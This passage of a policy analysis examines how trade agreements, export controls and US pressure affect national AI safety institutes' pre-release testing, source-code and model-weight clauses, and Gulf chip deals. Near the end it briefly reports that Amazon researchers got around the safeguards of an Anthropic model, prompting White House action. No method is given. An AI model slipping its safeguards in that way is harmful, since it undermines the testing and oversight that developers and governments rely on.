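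Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute that month. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

Politico described only a request, but the companies had reasons to treat it as more than that. The government had restricted Anthropic's models in June, and by July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

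On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again give the UK institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) notes that The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, though the wait for Mythos 5.1 was probably longer.

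No public evidence ties the dispute to trade. The American official gave a security reason, and the request came from a cybersecurity office, not from trade negotiators. Washington was still threatening Britain with tariffs over its digital services tax, so some suspicion was natural. But if Washington had been withholding models to win a trade concession, Britain would probably have had to concede something before it got them back. The tax was still 2 percent in late October, and Narayan gave his speech promising legislation the day after The Telegraph's report. Britain may have made a private promise, though nothing since then points to one. If there was a political motive besides security, the quarrel over AI policy at the United Nations is more likely than the tax.

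Even without a trade motive, the episode changed the bargaining position of the two governments. The White House cut off the institute's access by speaking to two companies. It did not need an investigation, a public hearing or a tariff that would have hurt American importers, and it could restore access just as easily. That makes threatening to cut off access an attractive tactic in a later trade dispute.

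Carrying out the threat would harm Americans too. If a developer stops sharing models with British testers, some of the flaws the testers would have found will reach its customers, most of whom have no part in the dispute.

### Proposals to close an institute

The trade documents that the United States agreed with Britain and the EU in 2025 contain no request to abolish, defund or merge a safety institute. Trump, Lutnick and Greer have publicly demanded changes to British and EU taxes, fines, platform laws and product standards, but not to testing bodies.

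The most serious threat to an institute's survival came from its own government and had no stated link to trade. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had guided the US center's work. The following month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees. The center was barely a year old and most of its staff were new, so cuts on that scale could have emptied it, though it survived. The cuts were part of a general reduction of the federal workforce, and no foreign government had asked for them.

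Congress might replace the center with something stronger. By December 2026, members had put forward three bills or drafts that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a regulator could absorb the center or leave it with little to do. The sponsors want more oversight of American developers, so a merger would strengthen testing. It would also make the American government's objections to foreign testing laws harder to defend.

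Britain has added funding rather than closing its safety institute. The Budget set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and wants it to draft new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

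Ministers have also rearranged the departments that deal with AI. Narayan now attends cabinet, and his October speech came from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The second of these combines subjects that separate departments handled when Britain negotiated its 2025 deals. This may make British policy more coherent, but it also lets ministers settle a trade-off between science and trade within one department, where Parliament and the public will see less of the argument.

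### What closure would buy

Suppose Washington asked Britain to close its institute in return for a lower tariff. The Treasury would save about £80 million a year, the figure Metreweli gave for the institute's funding. That is roughly a tenth of what the digital services tax brings in. American companies would gain very little, because the institute cannot fine them, charge them or delay a release. Closure would free some of their engineers' time and remove the risk of letting outsiders use versions of a model without safeguards.

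In return, AI companies would lose a skilled team that looks for weaknesses in their products for free. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US center more money and support, ABC News reported. A company that saw voluntary government testing mainly as a burden would be unlikely to do that.

British ministers would lose much more. In its letter of November 2026, the institute told Prime Minister Burnham plainly how fast AI development might accelerate and how poor the evidence for current safety methods was. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, but they have a commercial interest in selling their models. Without its own testers, his government would have to rely on academics, private firms and whatever the US government chose to share to assess what the executives told it.

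Counting gains and losses in arbitrary units, as before, shows why this would be a poor trade. Suppose closing the institute is a gain of 1 for the United States and a loss of 3 for Britain. Washington would have to offer a tariff cut worth more than 3 to Britain to get something it values at 1. If it has only one such cut to offer, it would do better to ask Britain to drop the digital services tax, which Britain might accept and which would be worth far more to American companies.

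A negotiator might still seek the closure of the world's first safety institute for its symbolic value. Officials who regard "safety" as a cover for regulation could present it as a victory, regardless of how much it saved American companies. But the other government can more easily offer a symbolic concession by renaming its institute and keeping the staff. Washington also has little need to bargain for a weaker UK institute, because it can ask American companies to withhold their models, as it did in September, without giving Britain anything in return.

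This calculation would change if Parliament gave the institute the power to delay a model's release. Even a month's delay could cost the developer of a leading model a great deal of money, so American negotiators would have a reason to offer concessions in exchange for removing that power. The bill that British ministers keep putting off would make the institute more effective but also a more likely target in trade talks.

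### One tester or several

There is a respectable case for having fewer testing bodies, apart from any argument about tariffs. At least ten other countries have followed Britain's example and set up similar bodies. If all of them wanted to run the same test for knowledge of chemical weapons, a developer would have to prepare the same access many times in the few weeks before a release, and more people would be able to use the model with its safeguards switched off. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies cannot stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Every additional route into an unreleased model adds to that risk. Good testers are also scarce. One government could do the work properly and send the results to the others.

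The other governments would have to trust it, however. The United States is the obvious candidate, because its agencies have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But since the US center no longer publishes its reports, a British minister who relied on it would learn about a dangerous model only when Washington decided to say so.

Countries also have different systems to protect. In November 2026 Burnham said the speed and nature of a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested the attackers had used AI tools. A British team has more reason than an American one to find out what new models could do to British benefit payments or hospitals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the UK institute can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

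A second team may also catch what the first one misses. If each of two teams has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. Real teams share some blind spots, particularly if they use the same software and methods, so the true figure would be between 9 and 30 percent. Common standards save money partly by making testers more alike, which reduces the value of a second team.

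Institutes could avoid much of the waste by sharing the results of routine automated tests, where repetition adds little, and keeping separate teams for the longer attacks by human experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the UK institute to take on work that does not depend on early access to models, such as setting requirements for British testing firms and studying how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. Its staff would then still have useful work if the White House withheld models again, but they could not tell ministers what an unreleased model can do.

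## Trade clauses that limit AI testing and regulation

American developers could share new models with the UK institute again after 17 days, because the White House had only made a request. A promise in a trade agreement is harder to undo and can bind a country for decades, even though its negotiators cannot know which AI laws later governments will want to pass. The most important clause for pre-release testing is in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

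### Source-code clauses

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. Companies usually keep it secret and deliver a version meant only for machines. In the 2010s American firms complained that some governments, China's in particular, demanded source code before allowing a product onto the market. The firms feared the code would end up with local competitors.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, as reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars the three member governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The ban covers software owned by a person of another member country, including any algorithm expressed in the code. A second paragraph lets a regulator or court demand the same material for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination,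 enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but the government must then guard against unauthorized disclosure.

An earlier version appears in Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific trade pact now known as the CPTPP. Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) explains that the article covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The article does not mention algorithms, but it has no express exception for investigations.

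These clauses protect only companies from countries that signed the agreement. The United States withdrew from the original Trans-Pacific pact in 2017, so the CPTPP clause requires Britain, which joined in December 2024, to protect Canadian and Japanese developers but not American ones. Neither Britain nor the EU has a binding trade agreement with the United States that contains such a clause, so Britain's shelved AI bill could have required OpenAI to hand over its models without breaching one. Canada and Mexico do have to extend this protection to American companies, as does Japan under a 2019 digital trade agreement.

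In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the electronic commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. About 80 WTO members, not including the United States, settled on a text in July 2024 that has no such rule. Each country's duties on source code therefore depend on its other trade agreements.

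### The wider ban in the reciprocal trade agreements

The second Trump administration revived the clause in a stronger form. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten contain a source-code clause. Unlike the US frameworks with the EU and Britain, these agreements are binding, although each takes effect only after both sides complete domestic procedures and notify each other.

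Malaysia's clause is typical. The World Trade Institute's *Malaysia* gives the text signed on 26 October 2025, which bars Malaysia from making American companies provide "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. The United States makes no matching promise to Malaysian companies. The clause's list of what is protected is also much longer than the USMCA's, and an AI model is easier to describe as "a particular technology" than as source code.

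The exceptions vary, as the texts with Malaysia, Indonesia (World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026)) and Cambodia (World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*) show.

| Agreement | What the ban protects | Exception for a regulator's specific investigation | Other exceptions in the clause or chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | Not express | Critical infrastructure, government purchasing |
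| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Yes | Government purchasing |
| Malaysia | Technology, processes, source code, other proprietary knowledge | Yes | Critical infrastructure, government purchasing, financial safety |
| Indonesia | Same as Malaysia | Yes | Government purchasing |
| Cambodia | Same as Malaysia | Yes | None |

In the three reciprocal agreements, the exception for regulators is narrower than the ban. The ban covers all technology and proprietary knowledge, but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms. If a model's weights are "technology" and not source code, the exception does not apply, and a government cannot demand them as a condition of doing business.

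### A testing law put to the test

Suppose Canada bars developers from selling a frontier model, one of the most capable available, until its safety institute has tested the model for a month. The developer must supply a version without safeguards. An American company objects, and the US government brings a complaint under Article 19.16.

Canada would first argue that it had not asked for source code. The USMCA does not define the term, which ordinarily means the instructions that programmers write. Programmers do not write a model's weights, because training produces them. The program that runs the weights is source code in the ordinary sense, but it may be short and fairly standard, and reading it reveals little about what the model can do.

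The treaty defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". That could describe a trained model, which turns a prompt into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. But the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are stored in a separate file. On the wording alone, Canada has the better argument. The United States could reply that the clause is meant to protect trade secrets and that weights are the most valuable secret a developer has. A panel must consider a treaty's purpose as well as its words, so Canada could not be sure of winning.

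ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, which follows the agreement's 2026 review, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result. It had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

Canada could avoid most of this dispute by asking for less access. Testers who send prompts to a model on the developer's servers see neither its code nor its weights, even if the developer has switched off the safeguards. They can also fine-tune a model through the company's tools without receiving its weights. Much of the UK institute's testing works with this kind of access. Some research, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception, does need the weights. Inspecting them on the company's premises would not solve the legal problem, because the clause covers "access" as well as "transfer".

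| What the institute demands before sale | Under the USMCA | Under the agreement with Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through an interface, safeguards on | Almost certainly allowed | Probably allowed |
| Prompts or fine-tuning with safeguards off | Probably allowed | Doubtful, as this may be access to a "technology" |
| Model weights | Disputed | Probably banned |
| Code used to train the model | Banned unless the exception applies | Banned unless the exception applies |

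The parties would next dispute whether the duty is a condition of sale. In this example it is, because the developer cannot sell the model until the test is over. A law that let sales go ahead but fined companies for withholding a model would be easier to defend. Larger fines would weaken that defence, because a fine large enough to drive a company from the market works much like a ban on sale.

Voluntary testing does not breach the USMCA, because the government requires nothing. The reciprocal agreements are also stricter on this point, forbidding a partner to "enforce any undertaking" to provide technology as a condition for doing business. If a government that had signed one persuaded developers to promise access and later made those promises binding, as British ministers once planned to do, it could violate this ban.

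If Canada lost on both points, it would turn to the exception for regulators, which covers a "regulatory body or judicial authority". Most safety institutes are neither, but Parliament could address this by giving the institute regulatory powers or having an existing regulator order the test.

The harder question is whether a test that every new model must pass counts as a "specific" examination. Canada could argue that each test examines one named model for a defined list of dangers. The United States could answer that a standing duty on every large model is not specific. The American reading has an advantage, because if routine checks on all products qualified, a government could demand source code from everyone before sale and the ban would mean almost nothing. A law would probably have a better chance of qualifying if it required the regulator to issue a separate order for each model,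 giving reasons such as a sharp rise in hacking ability over the previous version.

The USMCA also excludes information that a government holds, and measures related to its collection. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 14 Digital Trade* expressly applies the same exclusion to source code. Canada could claim that test results, or even a copy of the model, are government-held information. But any source code that a government obtains becomes information it holds, so this reading would also leave the ban without effect.

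As a last defence, Canada could invoke security. The USMCA lets a government take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and its general exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks fit these exceptions well, but tests for bias in hiring do not. A government that wants to protect its testing from trade complaints therefore has a reason to limit its AI safety institute to security.

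Malaysia's agreement recognises that WTO rules preserve a country's right to protect essential security and pursue other public policies. The main texts of the agreements with Cambodia and Indonesia contain no such article, so a security defence would be less certain under them. A government facing a real danger might still act and defend its decision afterwards.

### Who decides whether a country has complied

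Canada would get a hearing before a panel, but the reciprocal agreements do not provide one. A government that thinks the other side has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consulting the other side "when practicable". In a dispute over Indonesian model tests, American officials would decide whether weights are a "technology" and then choose the penalty, so unclear wording is a much greater risk for Indonesia than for Canada.

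The agreements also leave Washington free to impose new tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade practices or national security, so even a partner that keeps every promise has no firm guarantee of a low rate. Several of them provide for restoring a partner's original "reciprocal" tariff as a penalty. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), this penalty would no longer be legal under American law after the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling. Washington could still impose Section 301 duties.

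The ruling disrupted the partners' deals, as it did the EU's, but the texts still contain the limits the partners accepted on their own laws. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicts that Indonesia's technology clauses will last even if the tariff terms lose their force.

Either side can end Indonesia's agreement with 30 days' notice and Malaysia's with 180. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* notes that all the agreements can be constantly modified and quickly terminated, and that Congress has no role in them. Formally, these clauses therefore restrict AI law less permanently than the USMCA does, but a government that depends on the American market may be reluctant to provoke Washington by leaving.

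### Trade secrets and outside audits

USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* presents the source-code clause as protection against forced disclosure, which is also the industry's main argument for it. CCIA says that without such clauses, regulators could use licensing or certification to obtain a company's algorithms and expose them to competitors. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists source-code protection among the most important commitments in the digital trade chapter.

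The risk of theft makes this argument stronger for AI than for most software. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, so each government that demanded a copy before sale would increase the risk to the public as well as to the developer.

Critics answer that AI rules are hard to enforce if nobody outside a company may examine how its product works. *Reversing Big Tech's power grab*, published in the Canadian magazine *The Monitor*, warns that Article 19.16 could impede efforts to regulate new AI technologies and to address the effects of social media algorithms on children's mental health. In a 2021 study for German consumer organisations, the legal scholar Kristina Irion concluded that source-code clauses would restrict the EU's right to regulate AI, including its right to require outside audits.

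The exception for regulators does not fully answer this criticism. Regulators usually open an investigation because something has gone wrong or because they suspect a problem, but the purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether there is any reason for suspicion. The exception also names only regulators and courts, so it would give little support to a law requiring developers to open their code to independent auditors, as companies open their books to accountants.

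The critics' case is stronger on code, weights and private auditors than on safety testing in general. Institutes can learn much of what they need by querying models through an interface, which the USMCA very probably permits. The reciprocal agreements are more concerning, because a ban on demanding "technology" could cover tests that reveal no trade secret. To satisfy both sides, negotiators could protect code and weights from transfer while stating that governments may require supervised access for safety tests.

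### Discrimination and digital taxes

A country could still face a discrimination complaint over a testing law that avoids the source-code clause. Article 19.4 of the USMCA bars a government from treating a digital product from another member country less favourably than similar products. A computer program made for sale counts as a digital product. An online chatbot may instead count as a service, which other chapters cover.

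All ten reciprocal agreements contain a similar promise to avoid measures that discriminate against American digital products, and nine also cover digital services. None defines discrimination. For example, a law might require tests for every model above a computing threshold, as the EU AI Act does, when most of the models above it are American. Commentary on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog raises the questions of whether discrimination refers to a law's effect or its intent, and whether a legitimate public purpose would excuse the law.

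The tax clauses ban digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", which clearly covers a neutral rule with an unequal effect. The clause on digital services omits those words, so a partner could argue that the drafters deliberately left unequal effects out of it. Malaysia could add that a footnote to its clause confirms its right to regulate in the public interest, although the footnote probably changes little, according to the blog.

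The tax clauses would in theory let Malaysia tax all digital companies equally, but a revenue threshold that mostly caught American firms would be open to challenge. Malaysia also agreed to remove a rule that made American social media and cloud companies pay 6 percent of their local revenue into a domestic fund. Because cloud companies supply much of the computing power behind AI services, removing the rule lowers the cost of selling those services in Malaysia.

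Some partners went further and promised to change specific rules. According to CCIA, Bangladesh must amend or repeal a 2021 regulation so that it no longer requires companies to give the authorities their encryption keys. Partners with little bargaining power, such as Bangladesh, can end up making very precise concessions on technology. The EU accepted nothing this specific about its digital laws in its own deal with Washington.

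### Accepting American tests

Governments often require proof that a product meets their rules before anyone may sell it. Trade officials call the process of checking this "conformity assessment". A manufacturer that sells in 50 countries would prefer a single assessment that all of them accept.

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government may regulate goods for purposes such as national security or human safety, but it must treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. Its rules must not restrict trade more than necessary, considering the risks of going without them. It should normally base them on relevant international standards where these exist. Members must also announce many rules in draft so that others can comment, as the EU did with its AI Act in 2021. These comments can lead to changes, but other members cannot veto a rule.

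Under the WTO agreement, governments should accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The reciprocal agreements mostly remove the freedom to make that judgement. Indonesia must let in American goods that comply with US standards, rules or assessment procedures "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Ecuador and Taiwan kept more control, because they need only accept American standards that are in line with international ones.

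These terms cover goods, including those with AI built in, but not a chatbot on a foreign server. Indonesia must accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements. If the device uses AI to read scans, Indonesian officials could not insist on testing it on Indonesian patients first, even if the developer had trained the AI mostly on data from Americans.

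In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles without approval from a government laboratory. Indonesia must accept these procedures and cannot put American cars through any additional process. It would therefore struggle to require its own test of driving software before sale, even though traffic in Jakarta differs considerably from traffic in American cities such as Phoenix.

CCIA argues that accepting common standards and tests speeds up the spread of AI-enabled devices and spares companies duplicate work. This is a real benefit, particularly for small countries that lack laboratories. When American law requires a thorough test, partner countries get the results without paying for them. But they may have to admit untested products if American law requires no test, because the agreements also require them to facilitate American procedures for goods that need no independent assessment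 in the United States.

Pre-release tests by the US center do not yet fit this system, because conformity assessment checks a product against a written requirement. The center neither certifies models nor has the power to reject them. A trading partner that accepted the center's reports instead of running its own tests would get information about a model's risks, but no proof that the model met any requirement.

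### Duties to consult Washington

Most of the reciprocal agreements oblige partners to publish draft regulations, consult the public and consider the comments, including those from foreigners. They do not require partners to get American permission for a new AI law. Argentina has three years to introduce the notice and consultation rules. American developers and local consumer groups can use these procedures to criticise a draft early. The procedures would somewhat delay a government that wanted to act quickly, perhaps after an AI accident, although Argentina's duties to publish drafts and consult apply only in normal circumstances.

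The stricter duties concern agreements with other countries. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before they enter a digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", a phrase that the texts do not define. Indonesia only has to "communicate" with Washington. Guatemala, Bangladesh and Taiwan could lose their U.S. deals if they sign agreements with certain countries, while the deals with Argentina, Ecuador and El Salvador contain no such clause. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog attributes these clauses mainly to American worries about China.

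Taiwan also promised not to make agreements with China on technologies such as AI, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). This promise is part of a set of research security measures, but it could rule out a joint safety project with Chinese scientists, even one that would benefit both sides.

So far the duties to consult have not stopped Asian governments from making digital rules together. On 14 November 2026 the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, signed an agreement with common rules on data flows, cybersecurity and AI, which should take effect in early 2027 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). An agreement among neighbours probably does not trigger the duties to consult, but a similar one with Beijing almost certainly would.

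### South Korea

South Korea made its digital promises without a binding agreement. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules within hours of meeting President Lee Jae-myung at the White House. An earlier version of the two countries' trade deal had left out digital services, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. The November version included them.

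The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) commits both countries to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including network usage fees and rules for online platforms. The promise about unnecessary barriers goes further than a ban on discrimination, because a law can treat every company alike and still create a barrier that someone considers unnecessary. CCIA expected the two governments to put the trade commitments into a bilateral agreement by the end of 2025, but in August 2026 it still listed the digital pledge as non-binding.

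The pledge had an immediate effect. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reported that the government and ruling party would probably have to put their Online Platform Act, which Lee had promised in his election campaign, on hold. ITIF's *Korean Government Should Push Against the Misleading Fairness Act* (2025) argued that the deal should end all online platform legislation in Korea. The text does not go that far, because it allows fair and necessary rules, but American lobbyists can now cite a presidential document against any Korean platform bill.

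South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, two months after the fact sheet. The National Assembly had passed it in December 2024. The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it adds duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but they do not have to submit them to a government body before release.

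The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act, and American business groups have complained more about Korea's platform bills than about the act. The government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year, but the largest possible fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Korean start-ups had also asked for more time to prepare, which could explain the delay in fines without American pressure.

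The pledge could still affect how Korea enforces the law. Large foreign AI companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, while Korean companies do not. The United States could call this discrimination. Korea could answer that its regulators can already reach Korean companies but need someone to contact at the foreign ones. The fact sheet sets up no panel to settle such a dispute, and a new tariff would hurt Korea's carmakers, like Europe's, more than losing one clause would hurt its AI regulators.

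## Access to chips and models as leverage over partners

Source-code clauses limit what other governments can demand from American developers, while export controls let the US government decide whether a country gets American chips and models, and on what terms.

A Commerce Department official who wants something from a buyer's government can leave the exporter's licence application unanswered. This requires no public finding, unlike a Section 301 tariff, and the main US export control law exempts licensing decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions normally face. Withholding a licence also loses Nvidia little revenue while chips are scarce, because the company can sell the same chips to someone else.

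A partner will concede more if it would take longer to replace the chips or models it cannot buy. Suppose a country would lose 10 units a year without American chips and would need three years to find a good substitute. It would lose 30 units in total, so it should accept any terms under which it loses less than that. If it could switch within a year, its limit would fall to 10. A supplier that often uses its leverage gives its customers a reason to find substitutes sooner.

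### From one rule to separate deals

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for access to advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented these terms, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. The rule would have required a licence for the chips worldwide and imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). It also dictated where buyers could install the chips and how they had to secure them, according to Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS.

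The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced few limits on buying advanced chips, while China, Russia and other countries of concern could buy none. Every other country got a quota of about 50,000 chips. MeriTalk reported that orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota.

Companies that met American security standards could exceed the quotas. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a trusted company based in the middle group could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. A government in that group could also double its national quota by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's. These terms were already a form of issue linkage, but they were public and the same for everyone.

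Many allies still disliked the rule. It treated Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states more strictly than France or Germany, although goods and services are supposed to move freely within the EU. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes the rule's introduction as probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations over AI.

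On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, which Engadget reported in *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* could become tied to the tariff negotiations. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were considering agreements with individual governments, which would make chips easier to use in trade talks. Older controls, which since 2023 had required licences to export advanced chips to the Gulf states and some other countries, remained in force.

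### The Gulf chip deals

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, and went on to the United Arab Emirates two days later. Both countries have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and both want to become centres of AI computing. The Emirates had already made concessions once to get American technology. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

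| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips discussed in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand over five years for Humain, a state-owned AI company, starting with 18,000 |
| Exports approved for the national company in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
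| Investment promised in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years, and data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates | $600 billion, raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025 |
| Security conditions | Align national security rules with America's, prevent diversion of chips, meet security and reporting requirements | Meet security and reporting requirements |

The investment totals cover far more than AI and are hard to take literally, since $1.4 trillion is more than twice what the Emirates' economy produces in a year. The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from press reports of a preliminary agreement that the governments did not publish. The November 2025 approvals are official. G42's 35,000 chips are about a third of the yearly share it had expected.

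Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had issued the first licences under the Emirati deal only after the Emirates made concrete plans to match the value of the chips with investment in the United States. Licences suit this kind of bargain because the United States can approve chips in batches, and a partner that stops investing or lets chips reach China risks losing the next batch. A tariff cut gives Washington similar leverage, but a partner can live with a higher tariff more easily than with a data centre short of chips.

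The Emirates might have received a comparable number of chips under Biden's rule. If G42 had qualified as a trusted company, it could have bought the equivalent of 160,000 chips a year, though that figure is measured in older, slower chips. The main difference is that Trump's deals require money in addition to the security that Biden's rule required.

The demands for investment and for security can conflict. Calcara and Meyers distinguish three purposes of US export controls: keeping technology from adversaries, preserving an American lead, and making deals. Investment in a Texas data centre does nothing to stop chip smuggling in Abu Dhabi, and an American official who discovered weak security there would have to weigh the investment the United States might lose by cutting off supply. Supporters of the deals answer that most of the Emirati chips are meant for American cloud companies, which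 control who uses them, and that a refusal would have led Gulf states to buy from Huawei.

The conditions made public also largely leave out AI safety. They are meant to keep chips from unauthorized users, but they do not require anyone to test the models Gulf companies train on those chips.

### Selling the whole stack

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. Each proposal must name its target countries and comply with US export controls. The government selects packages and supports them with diplomatic help and with loans, guarantees or other finance from agencies such as the Export-Import Bank.

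The programme offers a reward on mostly political conditions. In its AI Action Plan of the same month, the administration promised the full stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". A country that buys only chips can later switch to another company's models. If the chips, models and applications arrive together, it has to replace much more to change suppliers, and Washington can ask for more in return for continued supply. Calcara and Meyers think the plan was probably designed to increase this dependence.

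A related initiative, Pax Silica, brings governments together to secure AI supply chains. Its declaration had 24 participants by July 2026, according to the Brookings Institution analysis *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). Sweden and Greece had joined by April, but the EU as a body had not.

### Duties to follow American controls

Chips are small and valuable, so some will still reach China despite export controls if other countries let buyers resell them. The United States has therefore used trade documents to get partners to help enforce the controls.

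The EU's joint statement with the United States in August 2025 contains a conditional promise of this kind. The EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once those requirements were in place. The same passage includes the EU's plan to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, which Calcara and Meyers count among the commitments Europe made to avoid higher tariffs.

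Malaysia accepted firmer duties. In early July 2025, Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on Malaysian goods, and American officials were drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. A week after the tariff threat, on 14 July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. In the October trade agreement, Malaysia committed to cooperate with US export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining them.

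Malaysia also had its own reasons to act. It wants to attract data centres, which need American chips, and a reputation as a smuggling route could jeopardise that supply. The treaty duty goes beyond this interest because it can oblige Malaysia to support controls that Washington designed without consulting it. If Washington later relaxed a control in a bargain with Beijing, Malaysia would have borne the burden of enforcing it without sharing in what Washington gained. Calcara and Meyers report similar fears among Europeans that the United States will tighten or loosen controls as part of its negotiations with China. American approval of some chip sales to China has strengthened those fears.

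### The order of 12 June 2026

Until June 2026, US export controls on AI had mainly restricted chips. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

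Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an account that describes the export controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

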